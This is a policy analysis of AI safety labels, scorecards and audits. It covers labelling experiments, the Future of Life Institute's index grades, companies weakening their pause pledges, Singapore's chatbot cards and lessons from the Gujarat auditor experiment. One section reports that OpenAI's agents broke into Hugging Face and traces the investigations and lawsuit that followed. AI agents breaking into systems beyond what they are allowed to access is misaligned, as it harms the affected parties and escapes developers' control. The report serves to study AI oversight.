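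Buyers would undermine a voluntary scheme by treating unlabelled products as yellow. A company that expects a red light does better to stay out, and one that expects a yellow light would pay for an assessment and gain nothing. Only companies that expect a green light have a reason to take part, so the three-level label becomes a simple seal of approval. Unravelling, in which buyers' suspicion forces sellers to disclose, stops almost as soon as it starts. Pfeuffer concludes that labels with several levels should be compulsory.

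The third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues gives voluntary schemes a little more hope. Each participant rated two AI systems. Some people saw a label on one of them, and others saw no label on either. An unlabelled system scored 3.9 for competence among people who also saw a labelled one, compared with 4.2 among those who did not. Intention to use it was lower by about the same amount. A labelled rival therefore does some harm to a product without a label, though less than half as much as the label helps the product that has it. (The paper leaves it unclear whether the labelled system always came first. If some people rated the unlabelled one before they had seen any label, the true penalty is larger.)

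In that experiment, however, every unlabelled system came with a sentence saying it had not received a certification label, which companies don't volunteer in practice. In an app store, a missing seal would probably look more like the blank space in Pfeuffer's experiment, and buyers would have to notice it themselves. An issuer could avoid this problem by grading companies whether or not they apply, as the Future of Life Institute does, or by publishing a list of those that declined.

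In Pfeuffer's second experiment, the traffic lights changed what people thought of a product but not what they thought of its brand. A red light on one AI model might therefore do little damage to its developer's reputation, which matters when choosing between labelling models and rating developers. This is tentative, because the brands were invented and people saw each one with its label only once before judging it. Repeated red lights might do more damage to a real company's reputation.

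Labels had a stronger effect on people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI. They trusted products with green labels more than other people did, and products with red labels less. Similarly, in North Carolina, labels on failing schools mostly raised turnout among people who already voted. Public labels may therefore be most useful to people who are already engaged and have less need of them.

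### Choosing between good and bad AI systems

Unlike ratings on a questionnaire, the choices people made in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) affected how much they earned. The 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether a patch of skin looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence, for every correct answer, and learned straight away whether it was right.

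Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 15 per cent. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Some people saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score for each one. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the bad ones, which had done well in testing but had learned from poor data and failed in use. A low score therefore always meant a system was bad, but a high score didn't guarantee that it was good.

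The value of the scores depends on how many bad systems there are. Suppose six of the ten are bad. A system picked at random then gives the right answer 45 per cent of the time (0.4 × 90 plus 0.6 × 15). With scores, a buyer can rule out the four bad systems that scored low. A random pick from the remaining six, four of which are good, is right 65 per cent of the time. Erlei and colleagues assumed, from earlier studies, that people working alone would get about 55 per cent right. In this market, then, handing over a task beats working alone only if the buyer has the scores. The last column of the table shows how much better people actually did with the scores than without them.

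| Bad systems out of ten | Random pick is right | Random pick from high scorers is right | Extra correct answers per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

People who saw the scores used AI about as much as people who saw only the systems' names, but they chose better systems. The disclosure would have looked like a failure if it had been judged only by how many people used AI.

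The scores helped little when nine in ten systems were bad. In that case, even systems with high scores were wrong about two-thirds of the time. People would have done better to rely on themselves, but many kept using the AI.

Experience did little to make up for a lack of information. Erlei and colleagues asked people several times how many of the ten systems they thought were bad, and the guesses hardly improved over the 30 rounds. People overestimated the number when it was low and underestimated it when it was high. The researchers deliberately made learning difficult by replacing the pool after every decision, as if each purchase came from a large market. Real customers can stay with a system they like, but new AI models arrive so often that what customers learned about the last one may not apply to the next.

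Another group of 30 people saw everything, including the quality of the data behind each system. Their pool contained one good system and nine bad ones, and they could identify the good one every time. They answered about three more questions in ten correctly than people who saw only names. Yet they handed over only 57.7 per cent of the decisions to a system that was right nine times in ten. By answering the rest themselves, they lost an average of 147 coins, or about five correct answers out of 30.

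Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the AI, but they did not test these explanations. Because only 30 people had full information, and only in the worst market, the exact share could easily differ in a larger study. Still, the result suggests that a trustworthy label can steer people away from bad AI without persuading them to rely on good AI.

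An incomplete label can help if a bad mark reliably means a bad product. The grades now given to AI companies are less reliable, because a company may get a low grade only for disclosing too little. The experiment also favored labels more than a real market would. The researchers vouched for the scores, so participants had no issuer to doubt, and no seller could tune a system to score well on the test.

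### From accuracy to catastrophic risk

None of these studies tests whether a grade for catastrophic risk changes which AI system people use. In all of them, a good mark indicated some benefit to the person choosing: a more accurate diagnosis, safer personal data or a fairer review of a job application. Most safeguards against catastrophe protect other people. A chatbot that refuses to help design a biological weapon is no better at writing emails, and it may also refuse a few harmless requests.

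The effect on buyers could therefore be much smaller than the experiments suggest, though probably not zero. Some refrigerator buyers apparently valued the Energy Star seal for more than the energy it saved them, and some AI users may feel the same way about safety. To find out, researchers could give people free access to two similar assistants for a month, show half of them the developers' safety grades, and record which assistant each person was using at the end.

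The studies also did not test whether seeing a label made people more willing to support AI regulation. A failing grade might alarm people into demanding rules, but a reassuring seal might have the opposite effect. Most of this research treats greater trust as the goal, yet customers who trust an AI system more because of its seal may think the problem has been dealt with and see less need for a law requiring the inspection.

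## What AI companies and lawmakers have done since the scorecards appeared

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since December 2024. In that time, some of the companies it grades have published policies they used to keep private, and more of them answer the institute's questions. Over the same period, four leading companies weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. New laws, lawsuits and competition could explain most of these changes at least as well as the grades can.

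### Scores in four editions

The table shows each company's overall score and grade. Z.ai appeared as Zhipu AI in the first two editions.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
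| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| Z.ai | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) |

The six companies graded in all four editions of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index averaged 1.25 in the first, then 1.57, 1.74 and 1.63. Part of the early rise comes from changes to the index. The first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), used 42 indicators, including one on carbon offsets, and the second used 33.

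OpenAI gained 0.78 points between those two editions, more than any other company. About half of the gain came from the transparency domain, where its grade rose from D- to B in seven months. The institute had moved lobbying out of that domain and added indicators such as whether a company publishes a description of how its models should behave, and OpenAI had published one. OpenAI had also started answering the survey. In the first edition, a company that didn't answer lost one grade step in the transparency domain, but this lowered its overall score by only about 0.05 points.

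In the December 2025 edition of its scorecard, the Future of Life Institute again moved lobbying to a different grading category, this time from governance to information sharing. Anthropic's governance grade fell from A- to B-, even though the institute credited the company with improving its governance. Anthropic had supported safety laws more than its American rivals had, so the move probably lowered its governance grade. Two new reviewers had also joined the panel.

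The last two editions are easier to compare, because the institute kept all 35 indicators, added two and changed few reviewers. Of the eight companies graded in both editions, seven scored lower in July 2026 and Meta scored higher. Some of the falls were trivial, such as the 0.03-point drop that lowered OpenAI's letter grade, but xAI and DeepSeek each fell by more than half a point. The new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, can't explain much of xAI's fall, because both belong to the domain on current harms, where xAI already had an F.

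Survey participation rose from two of six companies to three of seven, then five of eight. In July 2026 it was five of nine, as Meta answered for the first time and xAI stopped answering. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, called the turnout a sign that companies care, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. It at least suggests that they think not answering looks bad. Answering also earns credit in the index, so some may have replied to improve their grade.

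Scores on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index are even harder to compare over time. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. The researchers searched for information themselves for the first edition but asked developers to supply it for the second. They also changed the questions for the third, so a developer could have disclosed more in 2025 than in 2024 and still scored lower.

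### Whistleblowing policies and safety frameworks

The best case that the grades had an effect is in whistleblowing. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only graded company that had published its full policy on how staff can report safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to do the same. By December, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had given the institute details of their policies, and Anthropic had promised to publish its own. Anthropic had published it by July 2026. Meta had also shared some information. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that Tegmark cited Google's openness about its policy as an improvement.

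The advice was specific and easy to follow, and two of the four companies began to do so within months. But SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, also protects whistleblowers, so companies had a legal reason to review their whistleblowing policies at the same time. OpenAI published its policy only after journalists had revealed clauses that stopped former staff from criticising the company, and the index played no part in that decision.

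The July 2026 reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their published policies. They criticized Meta most harshly, which was enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from disparaging the company. Even the best policies scored at or near zero on how a company investigates complaints.

Safety frameworks also became more common. In December 2024 only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had one. Meta and xAI had published theirs by the end of 2025, and the institute listed this as progress. However, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, months before anyone graded them, all six companies in the first edition had promised to write frameworks. Anthropic's example may also have contributed. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) reports that 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first in 2023.

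Law is the most likely reason for the updates that followed. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has similar provisions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta issued new documents in March and April 2026, and the Future of Life Institute itself links them to approaching deadlines in America and Europe.

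Bad grades alone do not seem to be enough to make a company publish a framework. Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had none in July 2026, although the institute had graded three of them before. Z.ai was on its fourth report card, and the institute had reminded it a year earlier that it had promised a framework in Seoul. All five companies with a framework are American or have an American parent, while the other four are Chinese or French.

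Other improvements may also have causes other than the grades. Reviewers noticed that Meta had begun to take the risks of advanced AI more seriously after it changed its leadership. In December 2025 the institute advised OpenAI to do more to prevent suicides among ChatGPT users, but a bereaved family had already sued the company that summer. Unlike a failing grade, a lawsuit can force a company to pay damages. Reviewers mentioned a jury finding of $375 million against Meta over children's safety.

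### How four companies weakened their pause pledges

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to stop. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

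Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for easing its safety restrictions. First, its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, for example, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. An executive told TIME that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

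Williams and Freund, who study AI governance, write that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Restaurant inspectors in Los Angeles had a similar but weaker incentive when one more deduction would have dropped a restaurant below an A.

The pledge was also weaker than many people had thought. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. The second widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the company closely nevertheless saw the 2026 change as a broken commitment.

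Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals and grade its own progress on them. Williams and Freund came to see the new policy as the best of three realistic options. The other two were to pause and fall behind, or to keep the pledge and invoke the exception when the time came. They still worried that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework" and that other companies would copy the retreat but not the new reports.

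Whether safety suffered depends largely on whether Anthropic would ever have kept its pledge to pause. If not, the pledge only gave people false reassurance. But breaking an explicit public promise does a company more harm than publishing a worrying report and carrying on, and the prospect of that harm might have made a pause more likely.

In April 2025, OpenAI made some of its requirements depend on competitors' behaviour, so it could not have been copying Anthropic's 2026 policy. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, quotes Sabina Nong, who led the institute's research, as saying that Google DeepMind and Meta had "voided those commitments entirely". By the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all supported some form of pause, but only if rivals in several countries stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

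The panel condemned the retreat, and one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose in that edition from C+ to B-, and Meta's rose from D+ to C-. OpenAI's stayed at C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell, from C+ to C. Reviewers were grading whole documents, and the new ones were longer and more detailed, so a company could withdraw its most important promise and make up for it with better descriptions of threats and responsibilities.

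A customer or legislator who looked only at the letter grades would have concluded that Anthropic's framework had improved. An issuer could avoid this by capping the grade of any company that withdraws a safety commitment, much as Los Angeles County now takes extra points off restaurants it has had to close.

SB 53 did not prevent the retreat either. The provisions the institute quotes require a developer to describe its thresholds and safeguards but let the developer choose them, so a company can publish everything required and still promise less than it did the year before.

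Policies can also change faster than a panel can grade them. The reviewers' evidence on Anthropic described version 3.2 of its policy, from 29 April 2026. According to Anthropic's published version history, version 3.3 took effect on 26 May, eight days before the panel received the evidence.

### Replies from companies and coverage in the press

Mistral, which came last in July 2026, told Axios that the institute's index penalises open models, which customers can download and fit with whatever safety controls they need. It also said that letting a few companies decide privately what is safe for everyone else is itself a risk. This is a fair objection to some of the tests, but it does not explain why Mistral had no safety framework or whistleblowing policy, both of which a company with open models can still write.

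The claim that the index influences companies comes mainly from Tegmark, who told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He may well be right, since the institute corresponds with the companies and outsiders do not see those discussions, but he has an interest in saying so. When Anthropic explained why it rewrote its policy, it mentioned competitors, governments and the state of testing, but not the index.

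Journalists have covered every edition of the index. According to a list kept by the Future of Life Institute, TIME, CNBC and IEEE Spectrum covered the first, with IEEE Spectrum's headline referring to "lousy grades". Letter grades are easy to report, and a ranking lets readers compare famous companies. In July 2026, Axios and the radio programme Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) both led with the weakened pledges rather than the grades. News outlets had reported Anthropic's change in February, but the index put four companies' changes side by side, which made it harder for any of them to present its own as an isolated adjustment.

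### Grades in political campaigns

The institute uses the grades to argue for binding rules. Tegmark told Kulp that AI was "less regulated than sandwiches", because a sandwich shop needs a health inspection before it opens. The institute also launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026. These efforts put the grades in front of lawmakers, but the institute had been working on AI risk for years before it graded anyone, so the index gave existing campaigners a new tool.

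Other campaigners have borrowed the format. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website from October 2026, judges how well the company has kept the agreement with California's attorney general that allowed it to restructure. On board governance, it concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements but not the intent, because nine of the 11 directors of its nonprofit also sit on the board of the business. The site is narrower than the AI Safety Index and obviously hostile, but it has the advantage of measuring OpenAI against terms the company accepted and addressing an official who can enforce them.

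A grade would have far more political force if a law or a purchasing rule depended on it, as federal purchasing has depended on Energy Star since 1993. So far, laws seem mostly to have influenced the grades instead. The institute gives its reviewers extracts from SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as reference points for grading. The extracts require thresholds, safeguards and internal reviews, but none sets a minimum grade or mentions an outside rating.

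### What followed the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 index came out in the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had just received the panel's highest praise for risk assessment, but the institute had also identified a related weakness. OpenAI had said that outside testing of a model was finished only after staff were already using it widely, and the institute recommended assessing the risks before such internal use. Few people outside the field would have noticed this advice, but the break-in made the danger of unreleased models obvious within days.

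According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the California attorney general's office had announced an investigation by early September. OpenAI disclosed several other safety incidents later that month. It also wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, asking him to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times reported in November that California had sued OpenAI on the 16th, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

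Within four months, the break-in had led to a lawsuit, two investigations and a request for regulation from OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, according to the index's reviewers. The index had led to nothing comparable in 19 months and four editions. OpenAI had other reasons to ask for stricter rules, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and was under investigation, although the break-in had prompted that investigation.

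The comparison is somewhat unfair to the grades, because an incident on this scale creates victims, evidence and legal claims, which a grade cannot. Safeguards are supposed to prevent incidents, so a policy that gains support only after an incident comes too late to prevent it. Grades might still be useful afterward, when officials want to know which other companies have the same weakness. But the Federal Trade Commission didn't limit its demands to companies with poor grades, and Anthropic had come first in every edition.

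The grades sometimes follow incidents too. OpenAI's grade for current harms fell from B to C- between July and December 2025. The institute's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), attributes the lower scores in that domain largely to incidents involving ChatGPT. Newspapers had covered those incidents before the grade fell.

### Users who changed chatbots

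The best-known case of people switching AI products over a developer's conduct also began with a news event. In February 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models because it objected to fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. Some ChatGPT users switched to Claude over the following weeks.

The AI Safety Index is very unlikely to have prompted them, because its latest edition at the time gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same overall grade, a C+, and had no indicator for military use. Users instead had a simple story about a company that gave up money for a principle.

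Newspapers soon reported a possible link between Claude and an American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed around 120 children. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he didn't know how the system had been used, but that such a use would not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. The index's reviewers later criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements". Someone who had moved to Claude in February to avoid military AI might have chosen differently if they had known this.

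The episode shows that some people will change chatbots for reasons other than price or quality, which the labelling experiments could not establish because they used imaginary products. But these users were reacting to a conflict over weapons and surveillance, and might not care as much about a company's threshold for biological risk. They may also later switch back, and leaving one company does not necessarily mean they support rules for all AI companies.

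### Public support for safety rules in seven countries

Many people would prefer stricter AI rules if asked. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI and asked which was better. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether the government or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because they combined these features at random, they could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

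Putting safety first made the most difference. People chose proposals that did so 12 percentage points more often than proposals that favoured innovation (roughly 56 per cent of the time compared with 44). Preferences for government control and for international rules were about a quarter as strong. The preference for safety was clearest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small to distinguish from chance in China.

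Support for regulating AI did not depend on whether people were on the left or the right, or on how much they trusted their government, which is promising for anyone hoping to build a broad coalition. People cared more about safety if they thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally, so a grade that persuaded people of the danger might make them care more. People with high incomes, a good education and professional jobs cared less about safety, and they often have the most political influence.

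These respondents are not yet a constituency for AI safeguards. They gave up nothing by choosing the safer of two imaginary proposals. The experiment did not measure whether anyone would give up a better model for a safer one, vote on the issue or write to a legislator. It also did not test whether respondents knew that any particular safeguard existed. Someone who wants safe AI in general might not notice when a company withdraws a promise to pause.

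By December 2025 more than 120,000 people, including Z.ai's chief executive, had signed the institute's statement against developing superintelligence. Signing takes little effort, but the signatories have put their names to a position, and an organiser could ask them to do more. The businesses that defended Energy Star were far fewer, but they had paid staff, money at stake and a specific programme to save. In AI, the industry has much of that kind of organisation. The index's reviewers criticised OpenAI for its connection to Leading the Future, a political fund, while the company was changing its position on state safety laws.

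## Designs for an AI safety label and the objections to them

Journalists and campaigners use the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, but hardly any business would have to change its plans if the institute stopped publishing it. A grade that more people relied on might have stronger defenders. Three designs are realistic: an evaluation scorecard, a model safety label shown at the point of use, and a developer rating.

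### Three designs compared

| | Evaluation scorecard | Model safety label | Developer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Testing company or nonprofit | The company offering the product, or an outside certifier | Auditor with access to confidential records |
| Evidence | The same tests on every model | Tests of the finished product, including its filters and age checks | Internal documents, staff interviews, unreleased models |
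| Expires | When the developer changes the model | When the product changes, or after a few months | On a fixed date, or after a serious incident |
| Where people see it | Issuer's website and the news | First screen of the product, or its page in an app store | Contracts, insurance applications, company reports |
| Who would lose if it vanished | Businesses that use it to choose a model | Companies with a good label | Auditors, and any insurers and large buyers that rely on it |

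A scorecard is the easiest design to start, because anyone who can buy access to a model can test it, but it also goes out of date fastest. Developers sometimes update a model while an evaluator is still testing it, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A scorecard is also easy to replace. A business that used one free scorecard to choose a model can consult another the next day, so it has little reason to defend either.

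Labels for whole products already exist. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compared ten schemes for governing AI and rated only the Swiss Digital Trust Label strong at giving buyers a signal they could use. AIUC-1, a newer certificate for AI agents, comes with retesting every quarter, according to *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). An agent can change the day after a test, so quarterly retesting is a compromise between keeping the certificate accurate and limiting the cost of testing.

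*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for examining the whole developer, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it, and a label on a finished product would miss that harm. The paper proposes audits with four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At level 2 the auditor sees more confidential material and looks at risks across the company. At level 4 the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

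Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings. If one of them changed, the certificate would lapse or drop a level until the auditor reviewed it again. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could sell or carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the proposal. The argument about unreleased models still holds.

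### Singapore's chatbot info card

Singapore has come closest to a government label at the point of use. In May 2026 its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said the government was talking to technology companies about "nutrition labels" for consumer products with AI features. The government might start with a voluntary scheme and see how well the labels worked, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore in talks with tech firms about adding ‘nutrition labels’* (2026).

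By July the plan had become a "chatbot info card", described in *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The company that offers the chatbot writes the card, which should cover what the chatbot is for, how safe and reliable it is, what happens to users' data, and how to report a problem. Users should see a short safety statement and a link to the card the first time they open the chatbot.

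The company must make at least one concrete statement under each heading. "We take safety seriously" does not count, but a warning that the chatbot makes factual errors does. The company does not have to publish test scores, and nobody has to check what it writes. Two chatbots with very different safety records could therefore have equally good cards. The suggested topics include self-harm, bad medical advice and emotional dependence, but not cyberattacks or weapons. The card lists facts to protect consumers, and it would tell them almost nothing about catastrophic risk.

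Google, Meta, Singapore Airlines and two large banks are among the companies that intend to use the guidelines "as a reference" over the following six to 12 months, according to The Star's *AI chatbot providers urged to display 'info cards'* (2026). This promises very little, because a company could do it without ever publishing a card.

The provisions for children are just as loose. In May, Cassandra Lee, a member of parliament, asked whether the government would require safeguards such as age checks alongside the labels, according to the digital ministry (MDDI, 2026). The July guidelines only suggest that a company whose chatbot is open to under-18s describe its age checks, parental controls and limits on use. A company could meet the minimum by warning about factual errors, without mentioning children.

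Parents can get a franker opinion from Common Sense Media's ratings, but they have to look them up. *Embodied AI* (2025) proposes certifying AI in physical products before sale, with different tests for a child's toy and a self-driving limousine, but this is still only a proposal. The Cyber Trust Mark would cover a talking toy's security against hackers, but not what the toy says to a child.

### A rating required for government contracts

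A government could push developers to get a safety rating by buying AI only from those with a current one. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe a similar process with SOC 2, an auditing standard for how companies protect their customers' data. No law required it, but large corporate buyers began to demand it from suppliers until it was in effect compulsory. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write AI audits into their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence.

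The table lists predictions of who would gain a stake in such a rule and how each group would fare if the inspection behind the rating became easier to pass.

| Group | Stake in the rule | Effect of an easier inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the rating | Government sales, and an advantage over unrated rivals | Lower costs, but also more competitors |
| Software companies that build on rated models | Contracts that depend on a supplier's rating | More suppliers to choose from |
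| Purchasing officials | A check they do not have to do themselves | None that they would notice before an accident |
| Auditors | Fees | Careful ones lose work to cheaper rivals |
| Insurers, if the rule also requires insurance | Premiums based on the audit | More claims to pay |

Most of these groups would have a stake in the badge. A developer might, for example, earn $50 million a year from government contracts and spend $3 million on its audit. It would oppose abolishing the badge if it expected unrated rivals to take some of that business. But if a laxer audit cost $1 million, the developer would save $2 million and still qualify. Its lobbyists could defend the badge in public while asking for simpler inspections in private.

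A badly designed badge would make this worse. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of how public bodies vet AI products, asked interviewees about a "GovAI Stamp of Approval". The researchers had in mind a badge based on the quality of a vendor's factsheet, with better incentives for better badges. A vendor could then earn the top badge by writing an excellent factsheet for a mediocre product.

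Insurers are the group most likely to care about the inspection itself. If an insurer covers 50 developers for up to $100 million each and expects one in a hundred to make a full claim in a given year, its expected annual cost is $50 million. If lenient audits raised that chance to 1.5 in a hundred, the cost would be $75 million, and the insurer would want to investigate the increase.

However, that interest stops at the policy limit. A disaster that did $10 billion of damage would cost this insurer no more than an accident that did $100 million, so it would focus mostly on medium-sized risks. Insurers may also exclude AI from their policies altogether, and some have asked governments to approve such exclusions. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly and require AI suppliers to have explicit cover.

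An app-store rule would give app makers an even weaker stake in the label. They would need it to be listed, so many would object if the store removed their apps for lacking it, but they would gain nothing from a strict inspection. Google runs a large app store and also makes AI models, so it would judge its rivals' products alongside its own.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

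Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Factories chose and paid their own auditors. The rules included sensible precautions. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

The precautions did not work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes factories paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one would have cost around 40,000 for a typical textile plant. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

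With the state regulator, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half to a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning.
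4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the change cannot simply reflect better auditors. Plants in the new system then reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, and the dirtiest plants had improved most.

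The researchers introduced the four parts together, so nobody can say which mattered most, although the bonus for accuracy seems to have helped on its own. The regulator's powers also mattered, because more honest reports might have changed nothing if the agency had been unable to close a factory or cut off its electricity. It reserved the harshest penalties for the worst polluters.

Nobody had much reason to defend the old audits, even though leniency had made them cheap for factories. The regulator thought them too unreliable to use, and industry sued unsuccessfully to have them abolished because the regulator was not following up on them.

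### The auditors promised to the White House

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, and the White House published their deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no fixed date to finish. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding.

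Gujarat at least decided who could be an auditor. Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, complains that the accord leaves open who qualifies, what counts as independence and how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its safety controls to audit them, agree on a narrow scope, and publish a favourable report. Another auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), wants rules partly to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both have a commercial interest, but the prices in Gujarat suggest that the worry about undercutting is justified. Careful auditors also have a stake in strict inspections, because they lose business when standards fall.

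Companies have already begun to choose evaluators. Anthropic, which gives METR employee-like access, is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. It says evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess. However, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture and acknowledged in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

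OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November and said this fulfilled its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as an employee.

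Evaluators depend on companies for continued cooperation as well as payment. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and argues that METR's staff are too close to the company socially to meet an accountant's standard of independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Other critics object to evaluators' politics. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about risks from AI.

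In its first large assessment under the new access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose the removals and listed what was missing, so readers know how much they must take on trust, which is more than most audits of AI companies have offered.

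Each part of the Gujarat remedy could be adapted to the accord:

- An independent body could assign the auditors. But Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI, so it would have to match specialists to jobs instead of drawing names at random.
- The six companies could pay into a common fund, and the body could pay the auditors from it.
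- A second evaluator could repeat a random sample of the tests. This would work for measurements, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but less well for a judgement that a company's risk is acceptable.
- Bonuses for accuracy would be the hardest part to copy. A pollution reading can be checked within days, whereas an auditor's mistake about a rare disaster might never come to light.

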